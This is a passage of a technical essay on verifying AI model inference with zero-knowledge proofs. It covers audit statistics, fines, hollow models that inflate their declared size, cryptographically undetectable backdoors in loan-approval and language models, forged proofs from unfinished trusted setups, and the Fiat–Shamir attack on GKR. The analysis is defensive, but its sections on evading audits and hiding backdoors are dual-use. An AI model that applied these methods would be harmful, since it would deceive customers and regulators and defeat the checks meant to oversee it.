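The number of audits the customer needs doesn't depend on total traffic. The roughly 10 audits in this example would be just as informative for a service with a billion requests. To catch the provider with probability 1 − η, the customer needs about ln(1/η)/(qd) audits. Zhang, Zhang and Qin derived the same formula for counting tells. A failed proof is an ideal tell, since an honest provider who computes exactly what the circuit prescribes never produces one.

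The value of d depends on the swap. Guo and colleagues measured it for several open models. When they replaced the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 with the 8-billion-weight version, between 42 and 99 per cent of answers failed, depending on the type of question. When they replaced 16-bit models with 8-bit copies, 1.3 to 10.3 per cent failed. The table applies the two formulas to values in this range, with one request in ten diverted.

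| Diverted answers that fail an audit (d) | Comparable case | Chance of detection in 1,000 requests, 1% audited | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | exact check, every substitute answer wrong | 63% | 29 |
| 42% | much smaller model, mathematics questions | 34% | 70 |
| 10% | 8-bit copy, near the best result | 10% | 299 |
| 1.3% | 8-bit copy, worst result | 1.3% | 2,303 |

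Even a few thousand audits a day would cost a large provider little. In Guo and colleagues' prototype, which uses secure hardware in place of a zk-SNARK, checking an answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, but recording the scores for ordinary requests slowed the service by at most 1 per cent. Kang and colleagues priced audits with zk-SNARKs for a small image classifier. Proving 366 randomly chosen predictions costs $60.96, and if all of them pass, the customer can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of all predictions are wrong. Google charged $1,500 for a million image predictions at the time, so the audits would add about 4 per cent to that price, on the generous assumption that Google's model would cost no more to prove than the small classifier.

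Honest providers can fail the kind of audit Guo and colleagues propose, because hardware rounding shifts the scores slightly. None of the few thousand honest requests they tested failed, and they estimate by extrapolation that fewer than one in 100,000 would. They still suggest tolerating up to three failures in a day's 3,000 audits. A provider whose cheating makes one audit in a thousand fail would exceed this limit on about one day in three, and would have roughly two chances in a million of staying within it every day for a month.

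These numbers look reassuring because they are calculated for a provider that cheats on a tenth of its traffic. Guo and colleagues assume at least that much cheating, reasoning that a provider can't save much money with less. *API-TAIL*, by contrast, treats diverting a small share of requests as the economically relevant case, because it saves money while leaving most responses untouched. If the provider diverts one request in a hundred to the 8-bit copy from the last row of the table, the customer needs about 23,000 audits.

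A provider that swaps the model for one particular request is caught with probability only ad, at most 1 per cent in the example, however much other traffic the customer audits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives a similar formula for customers who check random blocks of a recorded computation. If the provider has tampered with k blocks and the customer checks a fraction π of all blocks, the customer catches the tampering with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ. Tampering with a single step of training is hard to detect because it keeps k small.

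The provider can also influence d. In the toy model, it could use (3, 0) only when b is 0, and no audit of the answers would fail. A real provider could divert easy questions, on which it expects the two models to agree. Customers would lose little accuracy, but they would be paying for computation the provider never did.

### Rewards and penalties

South and colleagues suggest that the customer could pay a fee for each audit and receive a reward if the provider fails it. For a customer who audits at random with probability p, at a cost of c per audit, they propose a reward of c/p, which they say would cover the customer's costs on average.

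The formula doesn't hold in general. Let f be the probability that a random audit fails, which is qd in the notation above. Each audit costs c and brings in a reward R with probability f, so the customer breaks even when fR = c, or

> R = c/f = c/(qd)

For a given reward, how often the customer audits doesn't affect whether they break even, because auditing twice as often doubles both the fees and the average winnings. Suppose an audit costs $1 and the customer audits 1 per cent of requests, so the proposed reward is $100. If one audit in ten fails, the customer makes an average profit of $9 per audit, and a $10 reward would have been enough to break even. If one in a thousand fails, the customer loses an average of 90 cents per audit and would need a $1,000 reward to break even. A customer who audited every request would get a reward of only $1, and would break even only if every audit failed.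 The formula would be correct if p were the probability that an audit fails, but the customer doesn't know that probability in advance.

If the provider is honest, f is zero and no reward can cover the costs of auditing. Customers who want random audits must then treat the fees as a kind of insurance, or a regulator must make the provider pay, which South and colleagues consider reasonable where the law requires audits. Customers can raise f by auditing only answers that look wrong, which makes each audit more worthwhile but makes a substitute model with plausible answers harder to catch.

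In Kang and colleagues' scheme, the customer's reward for catching a failed proof depends on the size of the batch. The provider deposits at least 2KZ with the escrow service for a batch of K predictions, where Z is the cost of one proof. The customer can contest any of the predictions before the batch closes. If the proofs are valid, the customer pays 2Z for each one, which covers the provider's costs plus a profit. If any proof is missing or doesn't match, the customer gets the entire deposit. With a batch of 1,000 and the smallest permitted deposit, a customer who contests a few predictions at random gains money on average if more than about one prediction in 1,000 would fail.

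Large rewards give customers a motive to make an honest provider fail, so these rewards are safe only if there is a record that neither side can falsify.

To deter cheating, the penalty has to outweigh what the provider saves. Let s be the saving on each diverted request and F the fine for each failed audit. By diverting one more request, the provider gains s and risks F with probability ad. Cheating doesn't pay if

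> F > s/(ad)

If the provider saves one cent per diverted request and the customer audits one request in a hundred, a fine of just over $1 is enough to make diversion unprofitable, provided every diverted answer fails its audit. If only one in ten fails, the fine has to be more than $10. The required fine doesn't depend on q, the share of requests diverted, because each diverted request carries its own risk of a fine.

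This changes if the provider pays only once, for example by forfeiting a deposit when the customer first catches it. Suppose the deposit is $5, the contract covers 1,000 requests, and every diverted answer that is audited fails. A provider that diverts a tenth of the requests saves $1 but loses $3.16 on average, so it does better by staying honest. A provider that diverts all of them saves $10 and almost certainly loses the $5, so it still profits. A one-off penalty therefore has to exceed what the provider could save by cheating on every request in the contract.

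Honest providers must also rarely fail the audit. If an honest answer fails with probability φ, the smallest fine that deters cheating costs an honest provider an average of sφ/d per request. If honest answers failed half as often as diverted ones, an honest provider would lose half of what it could have saved by cheating. The failure rates that Guo and colleagues report are far enough apart to avoid this, though their rate for honest answers is an extrapolation.

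Fines deter only providers who can pay them and who cheat for money. A reseller with no known address can disappear, which is a good reason to require a deposit. A company that serves an untuned model because customers like it better, as in the Volkswagen scenario, may gain far more than it saves in computing costs, and s would have to include that gain.

### Predictable audits, refusals and delays

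The detection formula assumes that the provider can't tell which requests the customer will audit. If it can, it will pass every audit, however many there are, by sending those requests to the committed model and diverting only others. Customers create this risk when they announce an audit along with the question, follow a fixed schedule or use recognisable test questions. For this reason, South and colleagues prefer to issue the challenge after the provider has answered. In Guo and colleagues' system, the auditor poses as an ordinary user and reveals itself only once it has the response. The scheme assumes that the provider can't recognise the auditor, who would presumably need a new account after each audit.

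A safer method is for the provider to commit to all its answers before any are chosen at random for audit. *NanoZK* requires this order for audits that save computation by checking only some of a model's layers, and the same reasoning applies to choosing among answers. It recommends a public source of randomness but also mentions computing the choice from a hash of the provider's own commitments, which would be dangerous for small samples. If the provider diverts a tenth of its traffic and 10 answers are selected, there is a 35 per cent chance that all 10 are genuine. The provider can keep changing an irrelevant random number in its commitments and recomputing the hash until only genuine answers are selected, which would take about three attempts on average, and then publish only that version. The random numbers should come from a source that the provider can't influence, and be generated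 only after it has published its commitments.

The provider could also leave the diverted answers off the list from which the auditor draws. Franzese and colleagues prevent this by having customers send their hashes directly to the auditor or post them on a web server for the auditor to collect. Their design assumes that the provider can't invent customers. If it could, it might add nine fictitious, honestly answered requests for every real one, reducing q from 10 per cent to 1 per cent without changing anything for real customers. In its discussion of OATH, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that auditing real traffic also tests fairness on the questions customers asked. A provider that picks its own data for a fairness certificate can pick data that make the model look fairer than it is.

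A provider that can't prove an answer may choose not to reply, or may blame a technical fault. If the penalty for refusing is lighter than the penalty for failing, it will refuse whenever it has diverted the request. South et al. and Kang et al. therefore count a missing proof as a failed audit. Even a little leniency can let diversion go unpunished. Suppose a contract allows the provider to leave 5 per cent of challenges unanswered because of lost records and broken machines. A provider that diverts 5 per cent of its traffic can then ignore every challenge to a diverted request and, on average, stay within its allowance.

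The rule needs a deadline that leaves an honest provider enough time to make the proof. Until the deadline passes, the provider must keep the recorded data and the old weights, even if it has since updated the model. A customer who becomes suspicious later has no recourse. In Kang and colleagues' scheme, customers can't contest a prediction once its batch has closed, and in Guo and colleagues' scheme, the provider can delete its records after a set period.

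Providers also need protection, since a hostile customer could demand proofs just to run up their costs. Charging for unsuccessful challenges discourages this. Kang and colleagues' related protocol for testing a model's accuracy also covers the case where one side stalls and blames the other. The customer sends encrypted test data and publishes the key only after the provider signs a receipt. The escrow service can see who failed to take the next step and takes that party's deposit.

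Money can't undo a decision already made based on a wrong answer. South and colleagues accept that in high-risk settings customers may need a proof of every answer before they use it. A doctor who can't wait for a proof has to act on an unchecked answer, and only the prospect of a later audit discourages the provider from cheating.

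## What a proof about secret weights leaves open

Random audits catch a provider that commits to the toy weights (3, 2) and then answers with (3, 0), but they can't catch one that commits to (3, 0) from the start. Those weights still fit the declared architecture, y = w₁a + w₂b. On the input (4, 5) the provider answers 12, and the proof verifies because 3 · 4 + 0 · 5 is 12. Every other answer passes too, so d, the chance that an audited answer fails, is zero, and more audits or larger fines make no difference. The provider does one multiplication per question instead of two, because w₂b is always 0.

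The proof system has worked correctly, because the proved statement only requires the provider to know weights that open c and produce the answer. A proof guarantees a further property of the weights only if weights without that property couldn't meet these two conditions. For most properties that customers care about, they could. Bad weights meet the conditions as long as the provider reports their bad answers faithfully. So do weights from last year's model, or from a model anyone can download for free. If the commitment includes a random number, the customer can't recognise the free model from c.

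The architecture does set an upper limit on the number of weights. The toy circuit has room for two, so the customer knows that the committed model has no more than two weights, but not that both affect the output. The same reasoning applies to pruning, or removing weights to save computation. *NanoZK* includes unannounced pruning in its threat model, but a provider that prunes its model before committing to it will pass the check, which stops only pruning done after the commitment.

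### Declared size and actual work

Gong and colleagues, in their paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, showed that a small model can fill a large transformer without changing its answers. Transformers are the architecture behind most current language models, and their equations are far more complicated than the toy's. The provider chooses weights for a large declared model so that it gives exactly the same answers as a small one. It then answers customers with the small model and, when they ask for a proof, proves the same answers against the large circuit. Gong and colleagues call the result a hollow LLM.

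In their threat model, the provider has no control over the cryptography, including the circuit and the keys. The architecture is public and built into the circuit. The provider commits to the weights before serving anyone and never changes them afterwards. The customer sees only the question, the answer, the proof and whether the proof verifies. The provider controls only which weights it commits to, and a proof that keeps the weights secret necessarily hides that choice. For the same question and answer, the customer can't tell a hollow model's proof from a genuine large model's.

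In the experiments, the researchers declared a small transformer with 6 layers as a model with 12 layers, each twice as wide. A genuine model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long as the small one to read a question and 3.1 times as long to generate each token. Proving took almost the same amount of computation for both, at 4.8 and 4.7 times the amount for the small model declared honestly, and the proofs had the same length. The false declaration therefore saved about two thirds of the time spent generating text but did not reduce the computation needed for proofs.

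How much of its costs the provider saves this way depends on how often customers ask for proofs. Anchuri and colleagues put the usual overhead of a full cryptographic proof at a thousand times the original computation or more. Suppose an answer costs 1 unit with the small model and 3 units with a genuine large one, and a proof costs 3,000. If customers demand a proof of every answer, the hollow model lowers the total from 3,003 units to 3,001, a saving of less than 0.1%. If they audit one answer in a thousand, the average falls from 6 units to 4, a saving of a third. Frequent audits therefore weaken the motive for this fraud, even though they don't expose it. If customers pay for successful proofs, as in Kang and colleagues' scheme, the provider keeps the whole saving however often they audit.

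Gong and colleagues say they have found a gap between what zero-knowledge proofs establish and what people think they establish, not a flaw in the proofs' soundness. They cite, as an example, a glossary by Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, which tells readers that such a certificate contains the model's size and confirms that a particular computation took place. They do not cover models with public weights, hardware that attests to the code it runs, or tests of the model's behaviour, any of which might reveal a hollow model. The fraud is hypothetical for now. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, examined four vendors and found that none sells proofs of inference as a product.

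### When size matters to the customer

The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but questioned whether providers have a motive to overstate a model's size. They wrote that users often judge a model by its answers and don't care how many parameters (weights) it has. If a provider greatly overstates the size, users may notice that the answers are too weak, and if it overstates the size only slightly, it gains little. Gong and colleagues reply in the paper that modest exaggeration is the realistic case, since small savings add up over many requests. They don't measure how large an exaggeration would escape notice.

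The reviewers' objection is convincing when the price depends on measured quality. A hollow model is exactly as good as the small model inside it. Gong and colleagues claim "zero quality loss" relative to that small model, not to a genuine large one. An honest evaluation certificate would therefore show the small model's score. A customer who pays for 90 per cent accuracy on relevant questions, and gets it, has lost nothing if the provider found a cheaper way to achieve it.

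The objection fails when the price depends on size itself. A customer who pays more per token for a 70-billion-parameter model, assuming it costs more to run, is overcharged if most of those parameters do nothing. Gong and colleagues say that many pricing and governance schemes tie costs and quotas to declared size, but they give no source, so it is hard to judge how common this is.

Regulation can give providers a motive to overstate or understate a model's size. If a government gave larger models a larger share of scarce chips, a provider could use a hollow model to claim chips under false pretences. If it imposed extra duties on models above a certain size, providers would want to understate the size. The proof would help here, because a provider that declared a small architecture couldn't prove a larger model's answers, except where the two models happened to agree. The proof wouldn't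 help enforce a rule based on the amount of computation used in training, because the statement being proved doesn't cover how the weights were produced.

Good answers also don't make up for a false claim about a model's origin. Suppose a company says its medical model is a lightly adjusted version of an open model that independent researchers have studied for years. A hospital might buy it because of that research. If the weights come from somewhere else, the research doesn't apply, and the hospital can't infer from an equally good exam score how the model behaves on questions the exam left out.

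### Hidden behaviour

The most worrying inputs are ones that no customer would think to try. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well in all the bank's tests, but the company can sell any applicant instructions for changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model is certain to approve the loan.

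The paper proves two results about whether the bank could detect a backdoor. One applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and to a tester who can only ask it questions. If secure digital signatures exist, the company can add a backdoor such that no tester with feasible computing power will find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Someone who has seen several doctored applications still can't produce a new one without the key.

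The other result holds even when the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks, with a single hidden layer or a similar design. For these networks, the company can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers the procedure uses. To tell the resulting model from a clean one, the tester would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve.

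A correct proof of inference does not rule out such a backdoor. The committed model does approve the loan when it receives a doctored application, so the statement A(W, x) = "approve" is true, and the provider can prove it without swapping the model or forging anything. An evaluation certificate doesn't expose the backdoor either, since doctored inputs almost never occur in ordinary test data and the backdoored model scores as well as a clean one. If a regulator asks why the bank approved the loan, the bank can show a valid proof that the certified model made the decision, which makes the fraud look more legitimate than it would without a proof.

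When the weights are secret, customers can only ask the model questions, as the tester does in the more general of the two results, so that result applies to them. The provider must declare an architecture with enough room for the hidden mechanism. But customers can't see what the declared weights are for, and the hollow models show that much of an architecture can be free for other uses.

These results don't show that backdoors are common, and the case in which the tester has the weights remains partly unsettled. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can manipulate the model at least as well as someone with it, so the backdoor gives its owner no advantage. They prove a stronger result for deep networks, where even a tester with unlimited computing power could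 hardly tell a backdoored model from a clean one. But the networks must meet several conditions, including a first layer of fixed random numbers. The paper also calls earlier work covering some language models far from practical.

### Remedies and their costs

Publishing the weights would settle most of the questions about size and origin, because anyone could see that w₂ is 0 or compare the weights with those of known models. But the provider would give up its trade secret.

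Backdoors may survive publication of the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can persist even if the customer trains the model a little further. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is more encouraging about backdoors that an attacker plants only by adding mislabelled examples to the training data. It argues that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and reconstruct the rule for recognising the secret trigger. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this.

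Kaneko's result gives customers of a secret model little assurance. It assumes the defender has the weights, sees any hidden instructions, and has already collected examples of the trigger. It also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training, and a provider that trains its own model can do both.

A trusted inspector with confidential access to the weights could look for parts of the model that do nothing, for example by switching off components and checking whether the answers change. Gong and colleagues suggest this as one way to make cheating riskier. The inspector must then compute c itself from the files it examined. Otherwise the provider could show it a genuine large model and publish the commitment to one with parts that do nothing. The provider has to trust the inspector with the secret weights, and each new version of the model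 needs a new inspection. Even a perfect inspector could miss a backdoor, because some backdoors stay hidden from someone who has the weights.

The provider could instead prove more about the weights without revealing them. In the toy model, proving that neither weight is 0 would not be enough, because a provider with the weights (3, 3) can compute 3(a + b), which again takes one multiplication. Requiring the weights to differ as well would still allow (3, 1), which also takes one multiplication because multiplying by 1 requires no work. Gong and colleagues expect the same difficulty with large models, where a separate proof for every block of weights would also add a lot of computation. Customers would really want a proof that no method gives the same answers with less computation, but Gong and colleagues doubt that this is generally possible. Requiring such a proof might also disqualify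 honest providers, whose models often contain some redundancy.

Proving what the model can do is more promising than proving how much work it does. In *zkLLMPoT*, the provider commits to the weights before an auditor chooses test texts, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. The provider then proves how well the committed model predicts the texts. The proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though these times cover only the main operations. A good result on demanding texts gives the customer most of the assurance that a large model size was supposed to provide. It doesn't protect against a backdoor, because the auditor is very unlikely to choose a text that triggers it.

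Claims about a model's origin need a different kind of proof. *ZKPROV* (2025) links an answer to a committed description of the training data and to the differences between the model's weights and those of a base model. But the differences can be correct without showing what caused them. A proof of the whole training run would show this, but *zkLLMPoT* cites about 15 minutes of proving for each training step of a mid-sized image classifier. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, or the provider could still plant a backdoor through them. Goldwasser and colleagues add that such a proof suits customers who specify the training themselves and lack only the computers, but is much less useful to those who rely on the provider to decide how to train the model.

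For some tasks, customers can protect themselves without finding the backdoor or seeing the weights. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds on a 1980s method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a customer knows that the right answer for an input (a, b) has the form w₁a + w₂b. The customer wants the answer for (4, 5) but fears that someone has tampered with the model's response to that input. The customer can pick a random input, say (7, 1), add it to (4, 5) to get (11, 6), and ask the model about (7, 1) and (11, 6). If the weights are (3, 2), the answers are 23 and 45, and subtracting them gives 22, the right answer for (4, 5). A backdoor that affects only rare inputs is unlikely to affect either of these random-looking inputs.

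The method needs at least two answers instead of one, and twice as many proofs if the customer wants each answer proved. It also works only when the true answers follow a simple known pattern. The paper covers linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes small decision trees, all of which are much simpler than what people ask language models to do.

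## Cryptographic assumptions that keep false proofs out

The third of the six premises is that no provider can prove a false statement. Hollow models and backdoors don't violate it, because the provider proves only true statements about bad weights. A provider that could prove false statements wouldn't need either. After committing to the weights (3, 2), it could falsely claim that the output for the input (4, 5) is 1,000 and attach a proof that verifies. It would pass every audit, whichever model it had served, and could put any score on an evaluation certificate.

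Proofs in Groth16, a popular zk-SNARK, are 128 bytes long, and for every statement, true or false, some strings of that length pass the check. Soundness only means that finding such a string for a false statement is infeasible. Whether it is infeasible depends on who generated the system's public parameters, how well a hash function can replace a verifier's random questions, and how powerful the attacker's computers are.

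### The secret in the setup

Some proof systems need public parameters that someone must first generate from secret random numbers. This one-time step is the trusted setup. KZG commitments, which Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg invented, show why the numbers have to stay secret. To commit to the weights (w₁, w₂), the provider computes

> w₁ · s + w₂

where s is the secret number. The provider doesn't know s. The public parameters contain it only in encoded form, as a point on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add such points and multiply them by known numbers, which is enough to compute the commitment in encoded form, but nobody can feasibly recover s from its point. For longer lists of numbers, the parameters also include s², s³ and so on.

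If s is 7, the weights (3, 2) give 3s + 2 = 23, but (2, 9) and (0, 23) also give 23. Anyone who knows s can find such alternatives immediately and pass off any of them as the committed weights. Someone who doesn't know s can't find one, because a second pair would reveal s. For example, solving 3s + 2 = 2s + 9 gives s = 7. KZG-based proof systems commit to the whole witness in this way, so a provider that knows s can make its secret values appear to satisfy equations that they violate.

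Engineers call the secret numbers "toxic waste". Anyone who keeps them can forge proofs, as zkSecurity, a firm that audits zero-knowledge software, explains in *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*. Customers can't tell a forged proof from a real one. Leaking the numbers wouldn't reveal the model's weights, so the provider has no reason of its own to destroy them. If the provider runs the setup alone, it can promise to delete the numbers but can't show that no copy exists, so customers who didn't want to trust it about the model would still have to trust it about the deletion. If one of the customers ran the setup instead, that customer wouldn't have to worry about forged proofs, but everyone else, including a court, would have to trust that customer.

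The usual solution is a ceremony in which many people generate the secret together. Each participant multiplies the encoded secret by a random number, publishes the result with evidence that they did so correctly, and deletes the number. If three participants choose 2, 5 and 7, then s is 70, and nobody can work it out without all three numbers. One honest participant is therefore enough to keep s secret, even if all the others share their numbers. Sigma Prime's *Ethereum Foundation KZG Ceremony Security Assessment* describes such a ceremony for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The ceremony aimed for several thousand participants.

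A long list of participants is only rough evidence of safety, because one person can enter under many names. Customers who take part themselves have better evidence if the provider uses parameters that include their contribution, because they know that at least one participant deleted the number.

### Systems with and without a ceremony

Groth16 needs a two-phase ceremony. Different circuits can share the result of the first phase, but the second is specific to one circuit. New secret weights don't require a new second phase, but a provider that adds a layer or changes the number format has to repeat the second phase and find independent participants again. A small provider in a hurry might be tempted to run that phase alone. Groth16's proofs are very short, though, and the work of checking one hardly depends on the size of the circuit.

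In systems that use KZG commitments, such as PLONK, one setup ceremony serves every circuit up to some maximum size. *On the death of the trusted setup*, a blog post by a developer whose software still uses Groth16, argues that by 2026 the drawbacks of setup ceremonies far outweighed the savings from shorter proofs.

Other systems have no secret to destroy. Inner-product arguments also commit with points on an elliptic curve, but anyone can derive these points from public data, and nobody knows a number that links them. However, checking a proof takes longer as the circuit grows. Hash-based systems, such as STARKs, arrange the encoded witness in a tree of hashes and publish the root. Their proofs are usually much larger than those of Groth16.

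A customer can't always tell from the name of the proving software whether a provider's proofs depend on a trusted setup. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAUDIT, a protocol in which a provider proves that it trained its committed weights on a committed dataset and then answers audit questions about both. ZKAUDIT uses the proving library halo2, which works with either KZG commitments or inner-product arguments. With KZG, it can reuse parameters from an ongoing setup ceremony that had more than 75 participants at the time of writing. With inner-product arguments, it needs no trusted setup. The paper describes its guarantees as free of "any assumptions of trust", but this is strictly true only with inner-product arguments.

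### Veil Cash and FoomCash

In February 2026, people forged proofs against two cryptocurrency services, Veil Cash and FoomCash. zkSecurity counts these as the first known exploits of zero-knowledge circuits in live use. Neither service involved machine learning. Veil Cash let users withdraw a deposit without revealing which one was theirs, and FoomCash ran a lottery. Both relied on Groth16 proofs to show that a person was entitled to the money.

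The cause was an unfinished setup. A Groth16 verification key contains two values, γ and δ, that must be independent. The setup software gives both the same placeholder value, and each participant in the second phase then multiplies δ by a secret random number. At both services, nobody had contributed to the second phase, so δ still equalled γ. When the two are equal, the parts of the verifier's equation that tie a proof to a real witness can cancel out, so people without a witness could get their proofs accepted.

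At Veil Cash, someone made 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ETH each without depositing anything. DefiLlama, a site that tracks cryptocurrency finance, dates this to 20 or 21 February and values the 2.9 ETH at about $5,700. The person later returned the money, according to *Default Settings*, an article from Rekt, whose writers are anonymous.

More money was at stake at FoomCash, where two parties, both presenting themselves as friendly, drained $2.26 million on 26 February. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* reports, citing FoomCash's own statement, that the security firm Decurity returned $1.84 million and received a $100,000 fee. The other party kept $320,000 under FoomCash's public challenge to break its code. FoomCash's net loss was about $420,000. The challenge's winner is on zkSecurity's team, so zkSecurity has a stake in its account of the incident, but anyone can check the cause in the published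 keys.

An auditing firm had examined Veil Cash's code beforehand, but its audit didn't cover the verifier. zkSecurity admits that the same could have happened to one of its own clients, since auditors often don't see how a client deploys its system. It now intends to insist on reviewing deployment. After the exploits, another firm, Dedaub, searched many blockchains for verifiers with the same fault and found none with significant recent activity or funds.

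A customer of a machine-learning provider that uses Groth16 could rule out this mistake by checking that γ and δ differ. But a difference only shows that someone multiplied δ by some number, and that person may still have the number. The customer also needs the public record of the ceremony and must check that the verification key is the ceremony's final result.

A forged proof of inference would also be harder to notice than the forgery at FoomCash, because no money would go missing. Even in finance, forgeries can go unnoticed. zkSecurity notes that nobody knows whether anyone exploited an earlier flaw that would have let people counterfeit the cryptocurrency Zcash.

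### Letting a hash ask the questions

Most zk-SNARKs start out as a dialogue in which the verifier asks random questions. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) compares this to a professor who grades only 10 of a student's 100 homework problems. The student locks every answer in a box before the professor chooses which boxes to open. If half the answers are wrong, the chance that all 10 the professor checks are right is about 1 in 1,700. Proof systems strengthen these spot checks by encoding the witness so that a single violated equation affects a large share of the positions the verifier might inspect.

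A dialogue convinces only the person who asks the questions. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover should compute the questions itself, by hashing the statement and everything it has committed to so far. The prover can't choose convenient questions, because any change to its commitments changes the hash unpredictably, and anyone can recompute the hash later. (This fails if programmers leave part of the statement out of the hash, a software fault that OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) found in six systems.)

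The Fiat–Shamir transform gives a cheat more attempts, just as a provider gets more attempts when a hash of its own commitments selects the answers for audit. The student can keep hashing until the hash selects 10 correct answers, instead of having one attempt with a 1 in 1,700 chance of success. Proof systems must therefore make the chance of success per attempt so small, for instance 1 in 2¹²⁸, that no feasible number of attempts is likely to succeed.

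David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the Fiat-Shamir transform is secure if the hash function is a random oracle, an imaginary function that gives each new input a random output nobody can predict without querying it. Real hash functions are short public programs, so they aren't truly random. Arnon and Yogev write in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2025) that nearly all SNARK-based systems still assume this security result holds for real hash functions. Groth16 is an exception because its setup secrets replace the verifier's random questions.

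### The 2025 attack on GKR

The difference between a random oracle and a real hash function matters because a circuit can compute the hash function. Arnon and Yogev illustrate the danger with a deliberately bad proof system, whose verifier accepts if the circuit outputs either the claimed result or the verifier's random question. When the verifier sends the question interactively, the second condition is harmless because the prover must fix the circuit before receiving it. But if the question is a hash of data the prover knows, the prover can submit a circuit that computes this hash, and the verifier will accept a false claim.

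Cryptographers had known of such examples since the early 2000s, but all were contrived. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a proof system in commercial use had a similar weakness. The system was based on GKR, a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum that checks a circuit layer by layer. The prover claims an output, and the verifier's random questions reduce this to a claim about the previous layer, and so on back to the inputs. Neural networks also consist of layers, and several systems for proving inference resemble GKR.

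According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers designed a program that receives its own hash as a secret input, works out which questions will follow and sets its internal values to pass. They also showed how to hide this program inside one for any other task. The altered program gives the same results as the original, so testing it doesn't reveal the change, but the prover can "prove" an output that the program never gave. The attack works with any hash function.

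The attack does not contradict an earlier proof, recounted in an article in Communications of the ACM, that Fiat–Shamir is sound for GKR under standard assumptions. The attack concerns the version now in use, in which the prover also has a secret input. Proofs under standard assumptions also tend to require special hash functions, which Arnon and Yogev consider of limited practical use.

The attack requires a specially built circuit, so it doesn't help a provider forge proofs for an ordinary circuit that someone else wrote. The provider can't hide anything in a circuit that an independent party generates from the model's public architecture. But if the provider supplies the circuit, customers would have to find the hidden part among millions of equations. They couldn't reject every circuit that contains a hash function, because designs like that of Kang and colleagues need one to tie the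 weights to c.

Experts disagree about how dangerous the attack is in practice. The cryptographer Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the situations in which it works "still highly contrived". Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that in the near term he worries more about programming errors, since people would probably choose more efficient programs than the malicious ones. Ran Canetti considers the attack serious because complex code is hard to audit and someone could slip the malicious part in unnoticed. Canetti's concern seems more relevant to proofs of inference when the provider writes the circuit, because the provider is the suspect and customers can't choose a more efficient program.

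Polyhedra, which makes Expander, the affected system, received a warning before the paper appeared and quickly released a patch. If zkSecurity is right that Veil Cash was the first known exploit of a live circuit, no known theft used the GKR attack in the year after its discovery.

The patch followed a suggestion by the three researchers to make the hash function more complex than any circuit the system accepts, so that no circuit can compute it. Arnon and Yogev call this approach highly impractical as a general rule, because designers keep hash functions simple while the circuits people want to prove are large. In their own repair, the prover must solve a puzzle derived from its commitments before it can compute the questions. The puzzle takes more work than the circuit can perform, so the circuit can't predict the questions. The verifier receives the solution with the proof and can check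 the solution quickly. The extra work might be tolerable for machine learning, since proving is already so slow.

Arnon and Yogev's proof that their repair works assumes an idealised model and covers only three-message protocols, whereas GKR has many rounds. They don't claim that the repair stops other kinds of attack.

In *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK*, Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues (2025) examined Longfellow, a GKR-based system from Google that combines several defences. Longfellow proves only one specific computation, uses a hash function more complex than its circuit, and adds a long string of zeros to the hash input to make the hash still harder to compute. The reviewers found these measures adequate, but their independence is limited because three of the four work for Ligero, whose proof system Longfellow uses, and the fourth, Yogev, co-designed one of the defences.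 A machine-learning provider could copy the first defence by fixing one public architecture, but making the hash more complex than a large model's circuit would be much harder.

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack beyond GKR to systems that generate their equations by running a program, including variants of the well-known systems Spartan and Aurora. The weakness arises when the first random question depends on the program and not on the equations it generates. Fenzi proves that deriving the question from the equations removes this weakness. A tool that translates a model file into a circuit should therefore hash the resulting equations, since hashing only the file may not be enough.

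### Bits of security

Even in a system without such weaknesses, an attacker might get lucky. Cryptographers measure the remaining risk in bits. A system has λ bits of security if every attacker who performs T steps and succeeds with probability ν satisfies

> T/ν ≥ 2^λ

At 100 bits, someone who performs 2⁶⁰ steps, about a billion billion, has at most one chance in a trillion. For Longfellow, Cascudo and colleagues give the bound

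> chance of a forgery ≤ T · ε + 4.5 · T²/2^κ

where ε is the largest chance of passing any one round of questions by luck, and κ is the length of the hash in bits. The first term covers repeated attempts to get convenient questions. The second covers hash collisions, meaning two inputs with the same hash. It grows with the square of T because each new hash might match any of the earlier ones. With a 128-bit hash, 2⁶⁰ steps already push this term to 1.8 per cent. With a 256-bit hash it is negligible. As a rule, the hash has to be twice as long as the desired security level.

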